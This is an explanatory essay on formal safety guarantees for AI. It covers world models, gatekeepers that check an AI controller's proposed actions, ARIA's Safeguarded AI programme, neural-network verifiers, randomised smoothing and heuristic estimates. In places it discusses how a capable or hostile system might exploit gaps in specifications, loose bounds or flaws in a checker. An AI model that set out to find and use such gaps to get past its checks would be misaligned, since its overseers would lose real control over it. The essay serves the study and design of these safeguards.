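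AI safety lacks two of the things that made asymptotic guarantees useful in cryptography. Cryptographers could turn a theorem about "sufficiently large" keys into a standard because key length is measured in bits and people have spent decades measuring how hard factoring is. Nobody has comparable measurements for the quality of human judgement in training. A longer key also adds little computation for its owner and a great deal for an attacker, whereas giving an AI system more computing power may strengthen both the safeguards and the system they are meant to restrain.

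### False confidence

A guarantee could do harm if people trust it too much. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving describes two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", capable systems exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, so partial solutions are dangerous because they create a false sense of security. In "Basinland", training that starts near good behaviour tends to move closer to it, and partial solutions add up. The case for weak guarantees is much stronger in Basinland, but Irving does not know which world is closer to the truth.

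Proofs can also be wrong. MIRI gives the example of a digital signature scheme that Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. Two years later, other researchers showed that it was easy to break, because the proof contained an error. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, argues that the unreliability of proofs limits how confident anyone can be in their conclusions. To see the effect, let $a$ be the probability that a proof is correct and its assumptions hold, $\varepsilon$ the chance of harm that it then allows, and $h$ the chance of harm otherwise. Then

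$$P(\text{harm}) \le a\varepsilon + (1-a)h.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $a$ is 99% and $h$ is 10%, the total is about one in 1,000. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to one in a billion would hardly change it. It would help more to raise $a$, by checking the proof on a computer or testing its assumptions, or to lower $h$ with safeguards that do not depend on the theorem.

Muehlhauser responded to the danger of false confidence by wording his claims carefully. MIRI staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" for AI systems with good aims, and he presented proofs as a complement to testing that gives more confidence than one could otherwise have. A footnote quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In an informal argument, each extra step adds another chance of error. Muehlhauser also made the stronger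 claim that a Friendly AI that nobody had proved correct "definitely won't work", but his post does not establish this.

### Loose bounds and false assumptions

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that results about real systems are estimates, which are much less interesting than guarantees. In its example, knowing that a DNA synthesis machine would produce a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time is a poor substitute for knowing that it never would.

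The objection is right about deciding whether to run that machine, since a bound of 1% doesn't help anyone who can tolerate only one failure in a million. But a bound may still help someone decide what to improve, if it shows how the error depends on each resource. Suppose a developer can prove that the error is at most $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/m$, with $n$ training examples and $m$ hours of expert review. At $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.01. Doubling the review lowers the bound from 0.011 to 0.006, while doubling the examples barely changes it. A loose bound can still mislead the developer, because the real error may depend on the resources differently.

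The assumptions of a theorem may also never hold exactly. Irving compares simplified theories of AI to physicists' spherical cows, which are wrong in ways that help isolate one feature of a problem. Whether this defence succeeds depends on what happens when an assumption is slightly false. If 1% of the disk agent's backup records are wrong, it can lose at most the files those records cover, so the damage is proportional to the error. But if a theorem about debate assumes that no argument can fool the judge, a system may be able to win every debate with a single argument that does. Theorists can deal with the first kind of failure by proving a version of the theorem that allows for small errors. The second kind needs a different method or protection against the exception.

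### Effort that might help sooner

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) argues that AI safety will need many layers of defence rather than a single brilliant idea. It also predicts no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the large-scale use of powerful agents. If so, theorists who hope to deliver a finished solution just in time may be too late, and they might do more good by improving today's monitoring. Resolution acknowledges a related risk, that its recruiting may worsen the shortage of experienced alignment researchers.

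RESI's founders reply that AI companies do hardly any theory, so one more theorist adds something that another experimenter may not. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* estimates that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. To the concern that theory is too slow, RESI replies that definitions and impossibility results can improve current systems along the way. These replies support spending some of the field's effort on theory, but they don't show that it will produce anything usable within two or three years. Irving does not treat theory as a reason to keep building at the present pace, and he thinks AI companies should slow down now.

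### When should a weak guarantee change a decision?

A guarantee should change a decision if the decision-maker would choose differently after allowing for the chance that it does not apply. Suppose a developer will release a system only if the chance of a serious incident is below 1%, and testing alone leaves the estimate at 5%. A theorem limits the chance to 0.1% with the data and training that the developer has actually used. If the developer is 90% confident that the theorem applies, and the chance of an incident is still 5% if it doesn't, the formula above gives

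$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%,$$

and the developer can release the system. At 70% confidence the result is 1.57%, and the developer should not. The decision changes at about 82%, so this is the level of confidence that experiments on the assumptions would have to support.

The calculation also shows how false confidence can increase the risk. Suppose the developer removes some of the monitoring because of the theorem, and this raises the chance of an incident from 5% to 20% in the cases where the theorem fails. The total chance of an incident then rises to about 2.1%, even at 90% confidence in the theorem.

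A theorem that gives no rate supplies no value of $\varepsilon$ for the system at hand, so it cannot justify a release by this test. It can still justify a choice between two training methods that cost the same and do equally well in experiments, if only one is safe in the limit. Irving thinks the methods that work for alignment may be two to ten times slower than those that don't. A developer asked to accept that slowdown for a safer limit would have good reason to demand evidence that real training comes close to that limit.

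## Can an AI's actions be proved safe against a model of the world?

One can treat an AI system as a black box and check the actions it proposes, rather than prove what training will produce. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "guaranteed safe AI". A world model gives the possible effects of an action, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the action meets the specification in the world model.

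Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could confirm that a power-grid controller never sends a certain command, but not that the lights stay on. In the formal definition, the world model takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the true probabilities, and the verifier has to check every distribution in the set.

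### From proposal to decision

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, calls a check of this kind a "gatekeeper" and suggests electricity grids as an early use. In an invented and much simplified example, a city will need between 900 and 1,000 megawatts over the next hour. A local gas plant supplies 500, and two power lines that can carry 600 each bring in the rest. An AI controller proposes cutting the plant's output to 300 megawatts to save fuel.

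The world model allows any demand in that range, without attaching odds to it. It also assumes that each line fails during the hour with probability at most 1 in 5,000, that the two lines fail independently, and that an overloaded line shuts down and causes a blackout. The specification limits the chance of a blackout to 1 in 100,000:

$$\max_{P \in m(s,a)} P(\text{blackout}) \le 10^{-5}.$$

Here $s$ is the present state of the grid, $a$ is the proposed action, and $m(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that the world model returns.

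The verifier looks for the worst case. If demand reaches 1,000, the lines have to bring in 700, which takes both of them. The chance that at least one fails is about 4 in 10,000, or 40 times the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal and reports the case that broke the rule. The controller then proposes 400. Now the lines bring in at most 600, which either could carry alone, so a blackout requires both to fail. The chance of that is at most $(1/5{,}000)^2$, or 1 in 25 million, so the gatekeeper accepts.

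Its acceptance comes with a certificate that sets out the argument by listing the cases where no line, one line or both lines fail, with the arithmetic for each. A short program can check that the list is complete and the arithmetic correct. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the argument, but the operators must trust the checker, the specification and the world model. Dalrymple plans for AI systems to help write the world model and for teams of people to audit it.

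If the verifier can't find a proof in time, the gatekeeper rejects the action, even though it may be safe, and a backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well, but its guarantee covers more situations. It also takes over if measurements stop fitting the model. If demand climbed to 1,050, the certificate would no longer apply, and the backup could return the plant to 500 so that one line could again carry the imports alone.

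The assumption that the lines fail independently may also be wrong, and no monitor would help if a storm brought down both at once. If the chance of such a storm in a given hour is 1 in 10,000, the real risk is at least ten times the limit.

### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
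|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
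| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs alone |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules, every part of which people have audited | The same search, using internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
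| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | As level 6, but starting with the likeliest dangers |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The grid example would be at level 3 for its world model and specification and level 10 for its verifier. Level 5 for world models means using no model. It ranks highest because a property that holds in every possible world can't fail through a mistake about the actual one, but "no blackouts" doesn't hold in every possible world.

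Asymptotic correctness appears at verifier levels 6 and 7, just below what Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong guarantee. A level 6 verifier for the grid might repeatedly simulate the next hour with random failures. Like any random testing, this could miss a rare blackout for a long time. It would also need the probability of each level of demand, which the model doesn't supply. A level 7 verifier would instead search for the most dangerous level of demand, which here is 1,000.

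In 2024 ARIA decided to admit asymptotic estimates, which extended its programme from level 9 down to level 7. For these estimates, Dalrymple also allows a different kind of certificate, a complete record of one run of a randomised algorithm. The checker confirms that every step followed the algorithm and that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source, so the developer could not have chosen convenient ones. An estimate that passes these checks may still be far from the true value.

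The world model may also be correct only in the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the Bayesian posterior over possible world models, an idea that Yoshua Bengio has pursued as a way to bound harm. They expect the approximation to converge as the network gets larger or is trained more. Until it does, even a level 9 proof may rest on a wrong model.

### Proofs built into the hardware

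*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made a stricter proposal than the guaranteed safe AI framework, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote. It proposes that powerful devices require a proof of safety before they act. Software would be "proof-carrying code", which comes with a formal proof that running it satisfies a specification, and the hardware would only run programs with a valid proof. Suppose terrorists used AI to design a virus. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all of these checks.

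Guaranteed safe AI lets the controller be a neural network and lets the verifier give a probability. Tegmark and Omohundro instead expect that most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Developers would train a network to discover an algorithm and then have AI rewrite it as ordinary code, rather than try to prove things about the network's weights. The network could explain its knowledge, or another AI system could extract it by studying the network's internals. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a system able to turn all its knowledge into code might need to be at least as capable as the systems they want to make safe, in which case the method could arrive too late.

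They also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may find. The first step is correct for a complete model of the computer, since one could in principle check every state. But the only proof might be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search for a proof does not show that a flaw exists. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker. For example, no one can prove that an outsider will never guess a 128-bit key, but the chance of guessing it in one attempt is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$. A bound on the probability is enough in that case, and guaranteed safe AI allows for such bounds.

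### Is the world too complicated to model?

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique of both proposals, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, NASA engineers used a verification tool to rule out bugs in the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

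Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that precisely predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

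A reader of Dickson's post replied that the proposals address narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which might need only a reliable comparison with a list, though that would not stop someone from making a new virus. Dickson's objection does apply to another example in the same paper, an AI system that would bound the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence.

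Omohundro replied that proofs don't always require simulation. His example was a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight moving on a spring without friction. Its energy,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2,$$

never changes, where $m$ is the mass, $v$ its speed, $k$ the stiffness of the spring and $x$ the distance from rest. The first term can't be negative, so $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of rest for ever, and nobody has to calculate its path. Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* doubted that complex systems built from neural networks have any such simple laws. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could still impose constraints and prove that the systems obey them.

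Dalrymple and colleagues would handle what nobody can predict, such as what each person will do, by including every possibility in the world model. The verifier must then show that the action is safe in every case. The grid model treats demand this way. But the model must still predict well, because one that allows too many possibilities can be too cautious to be useful. If the grid model allowed demand of up to 2,000 megawatts, the lines and the plant together could not meet it, and the gatekeeper would reject every setting. A critic of the framework similarly argued that if the model can't distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered vulnerability, the gatekeeper can never let any code run.

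"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that any AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world predictable enough to model. That is plausible, but the system's own model might be impossible for people to audit. The paper acknowledges that an accurate model of human behaviour might itself have to be an artificial general intelligence, and that people may sometimes have to choose between a model they can understand and one that predicts well.

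Their last reply is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This helps an auditor who wants to challenge, for example, the assumption that power lines fail independently. But people may still be unable to write down enough of the assumptions, and a real-world test includes some effects the modellers never thought of.

Engineers already use approximate models to build things that stay safe for a long time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro suggested writing engineers' design rules in Lean, a proof assistant, so that anyone could check that an AI-designed bridge followed them. A commenter objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge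 to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro had already said that defence against hostile AI would need much higher standards than current engineering. Nobody has yet written such standards for bridges, let alone for most things an AI system might do.

### Can anyone define harm?

Even with a perfect world model, the verifier needs a definition of harm. One specification in ARIA's 2024 plan limits the chance that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. In the grid example, a blackout caused by both lines failing wouldn't count as harm, because it would have happened at the old setting too. But a blackout also wouldn't count if demand rose and the controller failed to respond, because the specification compares what the controller did with doing nothing.

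In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this by comparing outcomes with a default level of wellbeing. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Under this definition, failing to respond can be harmful. What counts as harm depends on who sets the default, because a one-hour power cut may be normal in one city and a disaster in another. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as only a starting point.

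Some harms may not depend on a system's output alone. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, wrote in her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the framework addresses systems that may be unsafe for people to deal with directly, because they could exploit human psychology. A reader of the post asked how anyone could specify that a system won't do this, or model everything it might persuade people to do. This problem is serious for a chatbot, but much less so for a controller that outputs only a number of megawatts.

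Agustín Martínez Suñé, who later joined ARIA, objected to Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of zero. He said that a specification can itself contain probabilities and that the aim is a quantifiable risk. This accurately describes the framework, although Tegmark and Omohundro do write about making harm provably impossible. Another critic, replying to Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this sort are feasible, and argued that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. Monitoring is still useful because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal signs that the model is wrong. But readers could easily take "guaranteed safe" to mean a guarantee without that condition.

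### Finding proofs and checking them

A proof may exist and still be too hard to find. Robin Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving every case. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to solve every case, because it can reject any action that arrives without a proof. When a commenter asked how anyone could verify an AI system whose behaviour was irreducibly complex, Omohundro replied that the infrastructure should refuse to act until the system itself supplied a proof. The gatekeeper may then reject many useful actions, and a rejection can be dangerous if a power grid needs a quick response.

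Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for mathematics that is only 300 lines long. But the number of candidates an AI system has to search to find a proof may double with each extra step. With two choices at each step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates. If the system can guess a correct halfway point, it can search for two 20-step proofs instead, with about two million candidates in total. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that language models would supply such halfway points.

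Advances in automated proof do not solve the other problems Dickson raised. He accepted that AI would help prove theorems, but saw little evidence that it would soon help as much with modelling the world or measuring its starting state. He also pointed out that a customer who receives a valid proof about a machine can't easily tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of them. This problem affects any guarantee about a deployed system.

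### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA set out to test the approach in practice with £59 million. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain where an AI system could outperform existing operations. He looked for domains that scientists already understand and can measure, and where small differences in starting conditions don't make every prediction unreliable. He hoped governments and companies might agree to use frontier AI only inside such systems if the demonstration worked. He thought they would have reason to agree if the research took less than 15 years and the systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

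The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects has 22 on theory, including work at the University of Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance. A further £14.2 million was available for software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning. In April 2025, nine teams received funding for applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

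In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the £18 million competition. Dalrymple said in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help.

ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications in physical systems, which was the most likely to lead to something like a working grid controller. The existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer way to access powerful models has less effect if people can get the same models without it.

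Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for AI agents that write and check proofs, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will end in 2027, and its first priority is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* argues that defenders need proofs because they must secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one successful chain of exploits. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects, including software to contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

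This work has a good precedent. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Proofs about software need a much simpler world model, because most of what matters is in the program and the hardware that runs it. They are also closer to the Perseverance proof, which Dickson accepts as useful, than to a proof that a city will keep its electricity.

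ARIA changed direction because AI was advancing quickly, not because world models had failed, so the disputed claims about them remain largely untested. In the physical domains, one team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with industrial partners. As of December 2026, ARIA has not reported an AI controller running a grid, a supply chain or a hospital under a proved safety bound.

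## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A gatekeeper checks the actions that a neural network proposes, but not how the network arrives at them. Other researchers try to prove claims about the network itself. After training, a network is a fixed formula, so a claim such as "no input in this range gives an output above 0.25" is either true or false, and in principle a calculation can settle it. But even a narrow range contains too many inputs to try one at a time.

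### Bounding every output at once

A neural-network verifier pushes the whole range through the network together. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.2), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a developer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.25.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. Since $x - 0.2$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0.8, $\text{ReLU}(x-0.2)$ lies between 0 and 0.8. Their difference, $y$, therefore lies between $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$ and $1 - 0 = 1$. These bounds are sound, but they don't prove the claim. The true range is 0 to 0.2, because $y$ equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 0.2 and stays at 0.2 from then on. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range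 because it doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same $x$. For $y$ to equal 1, $x$ would have to be 1 in one neuron and at most 0.2 in the other.

A tighter method describes each neuron by straight lines in $x$. $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is simply $x$ here, because $x$ is never negative. $\text{ReLU}(x-0.2)$ has a bend, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. The line $0.8x$ joins its endpoints and never falls below it, while the line $x - 0.2$ never rises above it. Substituting these gives

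$$x - 0.8x \;\le\; y \;\le\; x - (x - 0.2),$$

or $0.2x \le y \le 0.2$. The bounds are now 0 and 0.2, which is exact.

The result depends on a good choice of lines. Any line $\alpha(x - 0.2)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 also stays below the neuron's output and gives the upper bound $y \le 1 - 0.8\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 1, no better than before. Modern verifiers adjust these slopes automatically, much as training adjusts weights, until the bound stops improving.

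In a deep network the gaps between the lines add up, and even the best slopes may leave the bounds too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. In the example it would split at $x = 0.2$. Below that point $\text{ReLU}(x-0.2)$ is zero and $y = x$, while above it $y = x - (x - 0.2) = 0.2$, so neither case needs any approximation. The verifier sets aside each case in which it can prove the property and splits the others again. This is called branch and bound. For a ReLU network it eventually determines whether the property holds, but $n$ neurons whose input range includes the bend can produce up to $2^n$ cases. For 300 neurons that is about $10^{90}$, so the method works only if the bounds are tight enough to settle most cases early.

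### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable lines with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six sets of problems.

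| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which turns to advise | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings break the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
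| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | As above | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | As above, changing from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem about a network with 138 million weights but failed to solve 77 problems about transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more kinds of curved function, which are harder to approximate with straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer problems, also made the set harder by leaving out images that a simple method could already verify. These transformers have only two or three layers, and a language model with a billion weights is more than ten thousand times larger.

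Most of the properties concern small regions around particular inputs. For an image $x_0$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the usual one is

$$\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0).$$

On the transformer problems, $\epsilon$ is 1/255, or one step of brightness per colour. A proof covers only one image and its near neighbours, so developers attempt a proof for each of many test images and report the share that succeed, called the "certified accuracy". One classifier in the competition has a certified accuracy of 66% at a tolerance of 2/255, against an ordinary accuracy of 84%. A network of the same design trained for a tolerance of 8/255 reaches 35% certified and 57% ordinary accuracy. Both certified figures are statistics about test images, which suggest how often a proof will succeed on new images, but each new image still needs its own proof.

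The problems closest to chatbot safety concern classifiers that recognise, for example, a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained these lists. The task was to determine whether a classifier with about 4,000 weights gave the right label throughout the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving that the classifier did so in 418 and finding a point it got wrong in the other 662. The proofs cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

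Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. Act reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other verifier reported more than 123. That result deserves caution because Act gave ten wrong results elsewhere, and the designers of the transformer problems had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to detect. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round.

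AI may help build better verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to create the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. AI coding tools make verification software easier to write, but they don't reduce the number of cases a hard problem can produce.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. It doesn't require analysing the network's weights. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues derived a simple formula for how much an attacker must change the image to change that label.

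Let $p$ be the chance that a noisy copy receives the commonest label, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Moving the image a distance $d$ shifts the bell curve from which the noisy copies come, but the new curve overlaps the old one. However the network works, the label's new probability is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This stays above one half, so the label stays commonest, as long as $d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

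Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it from samples. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. If $p$ were below 0.9931, that would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 99.9% confidence, the answer is therefore safe from any change smaller than $0.5 \times 2.46 = 1.23$. An attacker could change every value in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image by about 2% and stay within that distance, if each value is between 0 and 1. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, the safe distance would rise only to about 1.9.

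As with the intervals that Nazeri and colleagues compute, the 99.9% refers only to chance in the sampling. If an image's certificate is false, an attacker may succeed on that image every time. A service that issued a million certificates a day at this confidence level could expect up to 1,000 false ones. The chances of failure also add up when a proof has several parts. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts the amount of noise to each image, so it must also certify that nearby images receive the same amount. If the two certificates fail with probability at most $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most $\alpha + \beta$.

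Smoothing applies to any classifier, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls its "black-box" property. In practice, the network has to handle noisy inputs well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply for networks trained only on clean images. The certificate covers the vote among noisy copies of the input rather than the original network's answer, and it shows that the result of the vote is stable, not that it is correct.

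### Shorter proofs from understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tried to base proofs on the reason a network gives the right answers, which neither branching nor noise uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. The paper proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest number in a list. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach.

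A simplified version shows why an explanation helps. Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. For lists of ten numbers, the same proof would take about $10^{18}$ runs.

Now suppose the explanation is that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it. A proof can check the attention one pair of numbers at a time, and there are only 2,016 pairs. If the larger number's attention score exceeds the smaller's by at least 5 in every pair, a largest number that appears once in a list of four receives at least

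$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx 98\%$$

of the attention. (If it appears more than once, its copies together receive even more.) The proof then has to show only that the remaining 2% can't change the answer, whichever numbers receive it.

The shorter proof may give a looser bound. For example, the difference in scores may be too small when two numbers are consecutive, such as 41 and 42. The proof must then count a list as a failure whenever it contains the number just below its largest. These lists make up 6.1% of the total, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of only 93.9%, even if the network gets every list right. Running the network on each of those lists would give the exact accuracy, but would take about a million more steps.

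Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it in practice, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. A researcher can therefore use the bound to judge an explanation, because one that is plausible but unfaithful will give a weak bound. Their main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". Weights contain small irregularities that no explanation covers, and a proof must assume that these combine in the worst possible way. If irregularities could shift one layer's output by 1%, and each of the next four layers could triple that shift, the proof would have to allow for a shift of 81%, even if the irregularities nearly always cancelled out.

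The networks in these experiments had a single layer and lacked the feed-forward parts that hold many of a normal transformer's weights. Even for these simple networks, Gross and colleagues could not greatly shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees for the typical case.

### Why replace a proof with an estimate?

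The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to align AI systems with human intentions, has worked on heuristic arguments since *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument derives an estimate from a network's structure by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. Under that assumption, small irregularities tend to cancel, so the estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst combination of them.

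An example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how much this can gain. Suppose a second program checks a model's outputs for catastrophes, and it raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

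A proof that used only the three separate probabilities could not establish a bound below $10^{-6}$, because the conditions might always occur together. The heuristic estimate is a trillion times lower, but it would rise to $10^{-12}$ if someone discovered that two of the conditions always coincide, and to $10^{-6}$ if all three do. The proved bound would remain true in each case. At a billion uses a day, the original estimate implies one catastrophe in 2.7 million years, and the highest implies 1,000 a day.

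ARC justifies relying on such estimates with the conjecture that large coincidences always have an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that simple heuristic arguments can be badly wrong, but says that a better argument would then show why. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, proposes two rules for a method that turns arguments into estimates. The method should be linear, meaning that its estimate for a sum equals the sum of its estimates for the terms, and it should respect proofs, meaning that its estimates never contradict a proven bound.

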